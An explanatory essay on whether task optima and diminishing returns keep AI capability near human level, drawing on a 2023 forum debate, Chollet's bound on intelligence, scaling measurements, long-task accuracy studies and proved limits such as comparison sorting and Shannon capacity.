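# Do Diminishing Returns Hold for Every Task? Performance Limits and the Range Above Human Ability

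## The argument from bounded tasks and the reply to it

The argument from bounded tasks concerns how much artificial intelligence (AI) could achieve after it surpasses the best humans. Many tasks have a best possible result. In tic-tac-toe, for example, even a system far cleverer than its opponent can only draw if the opponent makes no mistakes. Some writers infer that AI systems, however capable they become, will stay fairly close to human level in what they can get done. Others agree that single tasks have limits but think little follows from this about how far ability can rise across many tasks, or on tasks that no human has yet attempted.

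The dispute is about the width of the mildly superhuman range, which lies between the abilities of the best humans and those of systems that vastly surpass them. People measure that width in ability, resources or time, and do not always say which. If AI systems took decades to cross the range, humans would spend those decades working with machines somewhat better than themselves. If the crossing took months, a machine that narrowly beat human experts would be a poor guide to its successors.

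### Tasks, optima and headroom

A task here is a goal with a stated way of scoring how well an agent met it. The task optimum, or bound, is the best score any agent could reach under the task's rules and with the resources it allows. Headroom is the gap between the best human score, *h*, and the optimum, *s*, or *s* − *h*. Capability is an agent's general ability to do well across tasks, as distinct from its score on any one of them.

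In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three marks in a row wins. The nine squares can fill up in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, so a computer can check every line of play and confirm that either player can force at least a draw. A child can learn to do this by completing a row when possible, blocking the opponent's row when not, and avoiding the few early moves that let the opponent threaten two rows at once. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the optimum against a perfect opponent is ½. The child also scores ½, so the headroom is zero.

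That result depends on the scoring. If the score is instead the number of wins against a hundred ordinary people, some of whom blunder, a player who is good at setting traps will win more games than a child who only blocks. There is then headroom, although the board and the rules have not changed. The claim that tic-tac-toe has no headroom is about what a player can guarantee against the best opposition.

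Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that headroom can be small for two different reasons. A task may be so easy that humans do it almost perfectly, as in their example of tic-tac-toe. Or it may be so hard that nobody can do it well, which they call a "low ceiling". Calling fair coin tosses is about the purest case of a low ceiling, since a child gets half of them right on average and so would any other agent. As in tic-tac-toe, there is almost no room to improve, but here the best possible score is poor.

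Missing information can also put a low ceiling on performance, and more information can then raise it. The best possible diagnosis from a blurred scan, for example, may be little better than a doctor's, but a sharper scan would raise the limit for everyone. No extra measurement could improve predictions of an ideal coin toss in this way. Information should therefore count among the resources that a task allows, because a limit that holds for one set of observations may not hold for a richer one.

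Heninger and Johnson define superintelligence as a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics, because any limit on such a system also applies to less capable ones. They argue that some tasks have such limits, chiefly predicting systems where small uncertainties grow quickly. They write that many tasks undoubtedly still have ample room for improvement, and they don't argue that most tasks are limited in this way. They also find it a bit suspicious to assume that human intelligence is close to the maximum possible.

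### The exchange of 2023

In 2023, two commenters debated the general question on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. Their exchange appeared in the comments on *Full Transcript*, the text of an interview Eliezer Yudkowsky gave to the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. Yudkowsky has long argued that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone. One commenter, called the sceptic here, accepted that AI would pass human level but doubted that it would go far past it. The other, called the respondent, asked why it should stop there.

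The sceptic imagined that engineers would build such a system by assembling a large collection of automatically scored tasks at the edge of human ability and letting an AI system design successors that did better on them. Improvement would stop once the system had solved each task as far as the task permitted, because the scores would then provide no signal for further improvement. The sceptic compared this to an electronic amplifier, whose output voltage rises until it reaches the supply voltage and then stays there. The result would be a "low superintelligence", more capable than humans but not by the margin that separates humans from insects.

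The respondent doubted that mastering existing tasks would stop AI from improving. When a system masters a benchmark, human researchers write a harder one, and a system able to do the researchers' job could presumably do that too. The sceptic thought the limits of human designers would limit the tests, since people can only write and score tasks they understand. The sceptic also had more general reasons to expect progress to level off, which would apply to almost any way of building AI.

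One of the sceptic's claims was that gains grow with the logarithm of effort "on any task you can name". As a formula, this is score = *a* + *b* log(effort), where *a* and *b* are constants and *b* is positive. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the score, so ten equal steps require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the original effort. The sceptic took this from published measurements of how the prediction errors of language models shrink as developers add computing power and data, and assumed that the pattern was a law for all intelligence. The sceptic's example was an apple-picking robot, for which each increase in intelligence would add fewer apples per hour than the one before.

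The apple example fits a different claim at least as well. A robot's harvest stops rising when its arms can't move any faster or the trees are bare, whereas a logarithmic curve rises slowly but never stops. Both show diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before, but only the harvest has an upper limit.

The sceptic also argued that noise in existing observations limits what any method of analysis can extract from them, so progress eventually requires new experiments. A reasoner with infinite computing power might find many sets of physical laws that matched the present state of the world and have no way to tell which was true. The sceptic thought biology was an especially bad case, because most of what people have recorded about living things is coarse and partly wrong. An AI system would need large robotic laboratories to repeat the work,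 and it would have to keep far more data from each experiment than papers report, including data from failed experiments.

The sceptic then claimed that tasks have optima and gave an invented example. An AI system has to speed up a piece of code, with a fixed computer and a fixed amount of time to search for improvements, and it produces code 10% faster than the best humans can write. With infinite computing power and no new information, the same system produces code 11% faster than the best human code, which is the most the task allows. The sceptic added that the point would be the same if the figures were 1000% and 1010%.

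The respondent agreed that code can only become so fast, and that even a mind as far above humans as humans are above insects might speed up a sorting algorithm by only about 90%. The respondent compared this limit to a god's inability to make two plus two equal three, which doesn't show that the god is weak, but denied that such limits made the mildly superhuman range wide. Programs that play the board game Go, for instance, had spent only a short time at human level despite diminishing returns.

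The respondent agreed that data limits what a system can infer, but called that limit "extremely, extremely high", too high to hold a system near human level if computation is unlimited. If computation is limited, it becomes the constraint, which brings the discussion back to logarithmic returns. The respondent also noted that the coding example works against the claim about experiments, because a computer can run and time each candidate program, so more computing power is enough to produce the missing observations. This is a fair point about code, but neither the respondent nor the sceptic estimated where the general limit on inference lies.

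### The premises and the disputed steps

Neither commenter set the sceptic's case out step by step. In order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Most tasks have an optimum.
2. The best humans are already near it.
3. What remains out of reach needs data that thought cannot supply.
4. So much greater capability would change little overall.

The list covers how much improvement is possible, so it omits the logarithm, which describes the resources each improvement requires. Someone could reject all four statements and still think that progress above human level will take a lot of resources.

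It is easy, perhaps too easy, to accept that most tasks have an optimum. Once the rules fix the time, equipment and information, there is a best possible score, or at least a limit that scores can't exceed. This is true of tic-tac-toe and also of multiplying two 100-digit numbers in one second. The optimum in the multiplication task is the correct product, which an ordinary computer can find in that time while an unaided human can't come close.

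So the step from the first premise to the second is in dispute. We can't infer how close humans are to a task's optimum from the fact that it has one. Researchers have to find this out for each task, either by proving what the optimum is and measuring human performance against it, or by building something that outperforms humans.

The sceptic's two sets of figures for the coding example show the gap. If the best human code has a speed of 1, the AI system's code in the first version runs at 1.10 with limited computing power and 1.11 with infinite computing power. In the second version, where the AI system's code is 1000% and 1010% faster, the speeds are 11 and 11.1. Moving from limited to infinite computing power raises the speed by about 0.9% in both versions, but moving from human to machine raises it by 10% in the first and multiplies it by eleven in the second. Both versions have a bound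 with steeply diminishing returns near it, but humans are near that bound only in the first. The sceptic was right that changing the numbers made no difference to the claim about optima, but the claim about humans depends on them.

The premise about data is weak for code, for the reason the respondent gave, and much stronger for biology, which requires observing living organisms. Even in biology, though, a more capable agent may be able to obtain data that thought alone cannot supply, because agents can be better or worse at choosing informative experiments, designing instruments and running a laboratory. The sceptic conceded something close to this, describing limits from training tasks, hardware and robotics as "soft barriers" that intelligence could wear down given time. The respondent thought ten years would be ample, and by that point they were disagreeing less about whether a limit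 existed than about how long it would last.

The step to the conclusion is also disputed. If humans are close to the optimum on every task they now perform, a more capable system could not do much better on those tasks. To conclude that it would make little difference overall, one must also assume that the set of tasks will stay the same and that small gains on individual tasks remain small when combined.

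Yudkowsky argues against the first of these additions in *Full Transcript*, though he doesn't mention task optima. He says human intelligence showed itself mainly in the invention of new technologies, rather than in cleverer uses of the savanna's grass and trees. A study of savanna tasks might have found early humans only modestly ahead of other apes at gathering fruit, and it would have missed nearly everything that came later. This is a good objection to treating the list as fixed, but it is much weaker evidence about what comes next, because it rests on a single case and doesn't indicate how many comparably important inventions remain.

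### Chollet's bound on intelligence

The dispute returned in March 2026, when François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine reasoning, applied the idea of a bound to intelligence itself in a series of posts. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, since a ball that is already quite round can't get much rounder. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes the central passage and disputes it.

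According to Towell, the ratio measures how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. A system with a high ratio needs few examples. Chollet acknowledged that even smart individuals are not quite at the bound, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He thought people could get most of these from external tools.

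If Chollet is right, nobody has to check task by task whether humans are near the optimum, at least where learning efficiency decides the result. But a limit on efficiency does not limit total output. Physics sets a maximum efficiency for any heat engine working between two given temperatures, yet a ship's engine delivers thousands of times the power of a moped's. Similarly, two systems might learn equally well from each example while one studies a million times as many. Chollet needs his separate claim about external tools to account for that difference, and this is the part of his argument that Towell attacks hardest.

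Towell's first objection is that an optimum in learning is always relative to a set of problems. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, a result in the theory of learning and search that no method beats all others across every possible problem. He argues that human minds are close to the optimum for the kinds of problem that evolution selected them to solve, but may be far from it elsewhere. The theorem supports only part of this argument. It averages over all possible problems, including patternless ones that nobody will ever meet, so it can't show that humans do badly on problems that matter.

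His second objection is stronger. A notebook can store five hundred variables, but its owner can think about only a handful of them at once. The owner will therefore miss patterns that exist only in the joint behaviour of all five hundred, however good the notes are. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. That shape depends on how the protein's many building blocks interact, and researchers with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades.

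A defender of Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool that humans built and use. That answer protects the claim, but if "human performance" includes people equipped with any AI system they can build, then humans will be near the optimum whenever their machines are, and the comparison no longer measures any difference between AI and people. A meaningful comparison with the best human score must therefore specify which tools the human may use.

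The economist Noah Smith, discussing Chollet's claim later in 2026, thought it might well be correct for some kinds of thinking. He had suggested a year earlier that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at drawing patterns from sparse data and at forming judgements. His example was the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman at mathematics but sounds like merely a fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith was also trying to explain why AI systems could solve open problems in mathematics while employment and productivity had changed so little. Diminishing returns to intelligence would explain this, but so would slow institutions and other practical obstacles, and the economic figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

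Even so, Smith rejected the conclusion that more capable machines would change little. An AI system could have two advantages over people without being cleverer than they are. Data centre owners can run more copies of it whenever they add hardware, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate. It could also gather the small tricks now scattered among a factory's employees, many of whom could not put them into words.

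Smith also suggested, more speculatively, that some regularities in nature and society may be too intricate for anyone to understand or explain, yet regular enough for a machine to exploit. He called these "cloud laws". If they are common, Chollet is wrong that groups of people with ordinary computers can match what AI systems do in science, because people can only use patterns that individuals can understand and explain to each other. Smith's one worked example is human language, which decades of attempts failed to reduce to simple rules and which language models now handle fluently. He suggested plasmas, turbulent air and economies as other candidates, but had no comparable result for them.

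## What diminishing returns are measured against

In the 2023 exchange, the sceptic used "diminishing returns" for two different relationships. The logarithm related effort to a test score, while the apple-picking robot example related intelligence to apples picked per hour. One claim could be true even if the other is false, so anyone arguing about "returns to intelligence" has to specify the input and the output.

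The path from a research budget to a useful result has at least three links:

- Resources, such as computing power, data and researchers' time, produce capability.
- Capability produces a score on some task.
- The score has a practical value, such as income, lives saved or a contest won.

Returns can diminish when measured by performance but grow when measured by what that performance achieves. A sprinter who trains harder every year takes ever smaller fractions of a second off her time, but the last hundredth may separate a gold medal from fourth place. Conversely, a supermarket might double the speed of its checkout software for very little money and sell no more groceries.

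### Curves that flatten and curves that stop

The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), expected machines to surpass human intelligence but doubted that their ability would then grow exponentially. One of his reasons was that a system could improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a limited amount. Suppose its ability starts at 1, the first redesign adds ½, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, approaches 2 but never passes it.

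Roman Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that gains can shrink towards zero while their total grows without limit, as in the harmonic series (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …). He was partly answering his own claim from two years earlier that diminishing returns would set in quickly once a self-improving system had found the easy improvements.

Yampolskiy is right that shrinking gains don't imply a ceiling, but his example offers little support for rapid growth. The first *n* terms of the harmonic series add up to roughly ln *n* + 0.58, which is about 7.5 for a thousand terms and 14.4 for a million. A system whose gains followed this series would need about 1.8 million redesigns to reach twice the level it had after its first thousand.

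Walsh's ceiling, on the other hand, is low only because he chose to make each gain half as large as the one before. If each gain were 99% as large, the same system would approach 51 instead of 2. Neither writer had measurements to show which series, if any, real AI systems follow.

A bounded curve need not flatten early. Suppose a robot has one hour to pick an orchard. Doubling the speed of its arms doubles the number of apples it collects, until it can clear the orchard within the hour. After that, extra speed adds nothing. Returns don't diminish until they stop, so steady progress isn't evidence that the limit is far away. We also can't work out from the number of apples in the orchard how soon a robot will pick them all.

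### What more computing power has bought

Researchers can only infer capability from scores, so most measurements of the effect of added resources cover the first two links together. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of computing power and performance in five fields for *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. In each field, they fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the gain in performance that came with each tenfold increase in computing power.

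| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power accounts for | Data points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

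(Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts the score between them.)

This is the sceptic's logarithmic pattern. Progress looked steady because computing power grew so quickly, at rates from 38% a year in chess to 145% a year in protein prediction. The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

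The evidence is uneven. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein prediction and found usable computing figures for only five systems. Their oil result uses only BP's data, because they had too few data points for two other companies and did not trust the figures for a third company. They also calculated that result after removing a downward trend, which arose because drilling got harder as companies used up the easier sites.

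It is also hard to credit the gains to computing power alone, because programmers were improving their methods during the same years and a line fitted to the totals can't fully separate the two. Thompson and colleagues accept that their estimates include the changes in algorithms needed to use bigger machines. They also cite a test indicating that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 processor would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that a few years later. A better method can therefore increase chess strength at the same level of computing power, even if adding more computing power brings diminishing returns.

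The fitted logarithmic lines can also describe only part of the range, because both scales have a limit. The best protein predictor in the data scored 92 out of 100, so at 6.7 points per tenfold increase, the line would pass 100 before the end of a second tenfold increase. The line for three-day forecasts would reach an error of zero after about nine more tenfold increases.

The choice of scale matters even within the measured range. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent. The exponents ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 in absolute value. For chess it was 0.05, so doubling the computing power would raise a program's rating by about 3.5%. That small percentage doesn't mean much, because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary.

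We can also express the same chess result as odds. A lead of 242 points corresponds to an expected score of 80%, or odds of about 4 to 1. A hundred times the computing power would give a lead of 484 points, or odds of about 16 to 1. Measured this way, performance grows as computing power raised to an exponent of 0.6, twelve times the earlier exponent. Walsh made a similar point about the other side's claims, noting that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Without a natural unit of ability, anyone who claims that returns diminish sharply has to say which unit they are using and why that unit matters.

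For language models, the best-known measurements concern loss. Developers train these models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and loss measures how badly a model predicts it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the results of many training runs in 2022 with a formula that has become standard:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *A*, *B*, α and β are positive constants. *E* is the irreducible error, which exists because many sentences could continue in more than one way, so even the best possible predictor would sometimes be wrong. Both exponents were about 0.3, so using ten times as many parameters roughly halves *A*/*N*^α, and using ten times as much data roughly halves *B*/*D*^β.

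The sceptic's logarithm came from measurements like these, but this formula has a floor at *E*, while a logarithmic line would keep falling until the loss was below zero. Over a limited range the two can look much alike. The floor applies only to predicting the next token of a given kind of text, and it doesn't show what a model with a loss close to *E* could do.

By 2025, loss had become a less useful guide to progress. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) pointed out that developers had earlier relied on human demonstrations to refine their models, but could now also train them on rewards for getting results. Models could also spend more computation on reasoning before they answered. These changes made much longer tasks feasible, and the paper called for scaling laws that relate resources to the length of task a model can complete.

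### The value of another nine

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, adds a nine and cuts errors to a tenth. One argument for sharply diminishing returns values each nine by the profit it adds to a bet. An insurer sells a policy that pays $1,000,000 if some misfortune occurs, and the customer will pay at most $100,000 for it. If the insurer is 90% sure the misfortune won't occur, the expected payout is $100,000, so the insurer expects no profit. At 99%, the expected payout falls to $10,000, leaving an expected profit of $90,000. The next nine adds $9,000 and the one after that $900, so each is worth a tenth of the last.

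Now consider a task with many steps in which any error is fatal. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length it completes half the time:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Accuracy | Insurer's expected profit | Profit added by the last nine | Steps completed half the time |
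| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $0 | – | 7 |
| 99% | $90,000 | $90,000 | 69 |
| 99.9% | $99,000 | $9,000 | 693 |
| 99.99% | $99,900 | $900 | 6,931 |

Both results follow from the same four accuracies. The insurer can't earn more than the premium from one policy, so later nines of accuracy add little. The formula for the long task has no such cap, and each additional nine multiplies the length by ten.

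The cap applies again if the task has a fixed length. For a job of 1,000 steps, the chance of finishing without an error is about 0.004% at an accuracy of 99% per step, 37% at 99.9%, 90% at 99.99% and 99% at 99.999%. A system with 99% accuracy is useless for this job, one with 99.99% is fairly reliable, and one with 99.999% is only a little better. For a job of 50 steps, most of the improvement comes earlier, with success rates of 61%, 95% and 99.5% at the first three accuracies. The value of another nine therefore depends on the length of the jobs people want done. But a job with ten times as many steps isn't necessarily worth ten times as much.

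The insurance calculation also has a weakness, because it considers one customer at a time. Better prediction helps an insurer choose its customers but doesn't make them all safer. If one in ten applicants will make a claim, an insurer with perfect predictions accepts the other nine and rejects that one, who may go to a rival that can't predict who will claim. The rival then gets more than its share of risky customers and may have to raise its prices or close. So the value of a small gain in accuracy depends partly on how accurate an insurer's competitors are.

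### How long models can keep going

Sinha and colleagues derived the formula for long tasks and used it to explain how progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete grows quickly. To complete 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time, a system needs accuracies of about 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Its accuracy rises by less at each stage although the length doubles. Their real-world example was a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the length of software task models completed half the time was doubling about every seven months. (METR measures length by how long the task takes a person. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.)

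The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a task designed to need no planning and almost no knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

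They ran this on seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, was correct in fewer than half of its runs after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed correct in about half of its runs until turn 69. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% would produce a fall to one half by turn 15. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains from size did not appear to be diminishing, but the paper does not fit a law to them because it tests at most four sizes in a family.

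To find out why accuracy fell during a run, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the text. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. Frontier models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, so scale had largely fixed the length problem up to that point, but they still got worse after a record with errors.

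Errors in these models were therefore not independent, and the formula overestimated their performance. But Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so one possible explanation is that they worked out each turn afresh.

Reasoning also made a great difference when models received many words at once and were tested on the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle four words, whereas R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%.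 A short test would hardly distinguish Claude Sonnet 4 from GPT-5, but GPT-5 could complete lists five times as long.

The returns to even a single resource, such as computing power, depend on how developers use it. When a Gemma3 model produced many separate answers and the most common one was taken as the final answer, accuracy rose only slightly, though this used about as much text as written reasoning would have needed. Reasoning step by step did much better.

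Adding up numbers is very different from most useful work, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success at it is necessary but not sufficient. They also examined failed attempts at three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% showed something like self-conditioning, though judging which steps were wrong was subjective. Their scoring gave no credit for correcting a mistake, which is often possible in practice. If a system with 99% accuracy catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, the same rate as a system with 99.9% accuracy that makes no corrections. The length of task it completes half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693.

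Evidence on how often AI systems recover from errors is mixed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. The error behind the failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents notice an error and go on to succeed. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, every agent that ran short of food eventually found some and ate, and every builder whose site the simulation rejected eventually found a valid one. The agents did worse at remembering details when nothing signalled a mistake.

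The formula, then, seems too pessimistic where errors are obvious and easy to undo, and too optimistic where they go unnoticed and lead to more errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on them. It also reports that the same model completes longer tasks when engineers improve the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and handles retries. The length of the tasks a model can complete therefore depends on more than its accuracy.

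Another problem with using long tasks to answer the worry about diminishing returns is that the formula gives growing returns to accuracy, and greater accuracy takes more computing power. Suppose that the error per step falls as a power of computing power with an exponent of 0.3, like the reducible terms in the loss formula. Ten times the computing power then halves the error and doubles the length of task. The length can keep growing without limit, but each doubling takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. If there is also an irreducible error of one step in a thousand, the length completed half the time can never exceed 693 steps, however much computing power is used. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has shown that errors in real work follow the loss formula.

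### Small advantages in contests

Competition can also make a small difference in score have large effects. The essayist Gwern makes this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to people who infer from the mathematics of hard problems that AI will have modest effects. They argue that an AI system far better than humans would solve only slightly larger problems and so earn only slightly greater rewards. Gwern disputes nearly every step, arguing among other things that slightly better performance can bring much greater rewards.

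His main calculation comes from chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in each game. If we treat that as its chance of winning a game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. (Chess scores count a draw as half a win, so this is only approximate.)

But a 94% chance isn't a small advantage. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins only 59% of five-game matches. The figure rises to about 84% over 101 games and passes 99.9% over 1,001. Repetition turns a small advantage into near-certainty only if there are many rounds, the rounds are reasonably independent, and the weaker side doesn't catch up by studying its defeats. Chance has far more influence on a single election or battle than on a long series of games.

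The value of a small improvement also depends on the reward for it. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few per cent of revenue and which might still remove 1% or 2% of inefficiency from their planning. Suppose a company makes a profit of $3 million on revenue of $100 million. If better routing software saves it $1 million, its profit rises by a third, although it delivers the same parcels. The saving could be enough to drive a rival out of business. But if its rivals adopt the same software, competition will tend to lower prices, so the saving will go to customers and no company will keep the advantage.

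In this example, current performance is already close to the best possible, so the benefit to the whole economy is small, at about 1% of the cost of delivery. But it could still greatly affect who gets the business. Gwern's argument is therefore a strong reply to the claim that a narrowly superhuman system could not displace its human competitors. It is much weaker support for the claim that such a system would produce far more than they did, because one side's gain in a contest may be mostly the other side's loss.

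Some of Gwern's other examples depend on accumulation. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% will be about 59% richer after fifty years. The extra percentage point is worth more money to a large fund than to an ordinary saver because the fund starts with more. Gwern also notes that scientific output may be the product of several qualities, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If five such factors each improve by 10%, their product rises by 61%. The gain may be much smaller if the process depends on one step that is hard to improve.

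None of these mechanisms helps where there is no headroom, as in tic-tac-toe between careful players.

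## Tasks with a known best possible result

For some tasks, mathematicians or physicists have proved a limit that no agent can beat, so we can measure how far current performance falls short of it. In several well-known cases, the gap is very small. But each proof applies to a task with exact rules, and engineers have often got past a limit by changing one of the rules.

### Sorting by comparison

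Suppose a method for putting a list in order can learn about the items only by comparing them two at a time, like someone with a balance and a box of unmarked weights. If there are *n* items, they could start in any of *n*! orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of outcomes. If two starting orders led to the same sequence, the method would rearrange both lists in the same way and get at least one of them wrong. It therefore needs a separate sequence for every starting order:

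2ᵏ ≥ *n*!, or *k* ≥ log₂(*n*!)

Because log₂(1000!) is about 8,529.4, no method that relies on comparisons can guarantee to sort 1,000 items with fewer than 8,530 comparisons.

Merge sort, a standard method from the 1940s, splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items. For 1,000 items it needs at most 8,977 comparisons, about 5% more than the bound. In 1959 Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a more complicated method that needs at most 8,641, which is 1.3% more than the bound. Programmers rarely use it, because moving the items takes more time than the fewer comparisons save.

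Even that 1.3% may overstate the room for improvement, since the counting argument doesn't prove that any method can reach the bound. For 12 items the bound is 29 comparisons, but an exhaustive computer search by Mark Wells in 1965 showed that 30 are necessary.

The bound disappears if the method can do something other than compare. A teacher with 1,000 exam papers marked out of 100 can put each paper on one of 101 piles without ever comparing two papers. Computers do much the same in a method called counting sort, which takes four steps per item by the count that Sherry and Thompson (2021) give in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* For a million items that makes 4 million steps, whereas any comparison method needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. (A step and a comparison aren't quite the same amount of work, and counting sort is only practical when the range of possible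 values isn't much larger than the list.)

The limit also assumes the worst case. If a list of 1,000 items is already in order, 999 comparisons are enough to confirm it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of Timsort, which beats simpler methods on real data because most real lists are already partly sorted.

### Noisy channels and solar cells

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a limit on communication through noise. Take a channel that carries ones and zeros and flips each bit at random with probability *p*. Shannon showed that its capacity, in message bits per transmitted bit, is

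*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 11%, the capacity is almost exactly ½, so a message of 1,000 bits takes about 2,000 transmitted bits. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote uses 3,000 bits and still leaves about 3.4% of the message bits wrong. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, some code with long enough blocks makes errors as rare as the sender likes, and that no code can do so above capacity.

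Shannon's proof did not provide a practical code, and engineers took about half a century to find codes that came close to the limit. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues reported one that came within 0.04 decibels of it in simulations of a common kind of radio noise, which means it needed about 0.9% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. The code worked on blocks of ten million bits and left about one bit in a million wrong.

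Blocks of ten million bits are too long for a phone call, because the listener would hear nothing until a whole block had arrived, and shorter blocks have a lower limit. In 2010 Yury Polyanskiy, Vincent Poor and Sergio Verdú showed how to estimate it. If the channel flips 11% of bits and no more than one block in a thousand may fail, a block of 1,000 transmitted bits can carry only about 410 message bits, instead of 500. Other changes to the conditions raise the limit. Capacity grows with the range of frequencies a transmitter may use, and a phone with several antennas can often receive several streams of data at once. Mobile connections have become many times faster since 2001, even though the codes had almost no room left to improve by then.

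In 1961, William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated a physical limit on the efficiency of solar cells that absorb light with a single material. Every such material has a threshold energy. Photons (particles of light) with less energy than this pass through without producing current, and photons with more energy lose the excess as heat. A low threshold therefore wastes much of the energy of blue light, while a high one lets red light pass through. At the best threshold, a cell can convert at most about 33.7% of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity, after accounting for the light the cell itself must emit.

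For silicon, the usual material, the limit is about 29.4%. In 2025, the manufacturer LONGi reported a silicon cell with an efficiency of 27.8%, so a cell at the limit would produce only about 6% more electricity. In the same year, LONGi reported 34.9% from a cell with a layer of a second material, a perovskite, on top of the silicon. The perovskite absorbs the more energetic photons with less waste and lets the rest through to the silicon. This cell could exceed the 33.7% limit because Shockley and Queisser calculated that limit for cells made of a single material.

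Removing a restriction can never lower the best possible score, because every old method is still available. A bound on comparison sorting or on silicon cells therefore doesn't limit other methods, but some wider limits apply to every method. No solar cell can turn more than 100% of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity, so none will ever produce four times as much per square metre as LONGi's silicon cell. Any sorting method has to look at every item at least once. Anyone using a bound to argue that greater capability would achieve little needs one of these wider limits, which usually leave more room for improvement than the narrow ones.

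### The travelling salesman problem

A task can leave very little room for improvement even when nobody can find the best solution. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman must visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. For *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible round trips, which is about 60 million billion for 20 cities.

Checking every route is unnecessary, but the best known exact method with a guaranteed running time for every case, which dates from 1962, takes time proportional to *n*²2ⁿ for *n* cities. Each extra city more than doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle fewer than 20 more cities in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast exact method exists, but nobody has proved this, whereas the limit on sorting has been proved.

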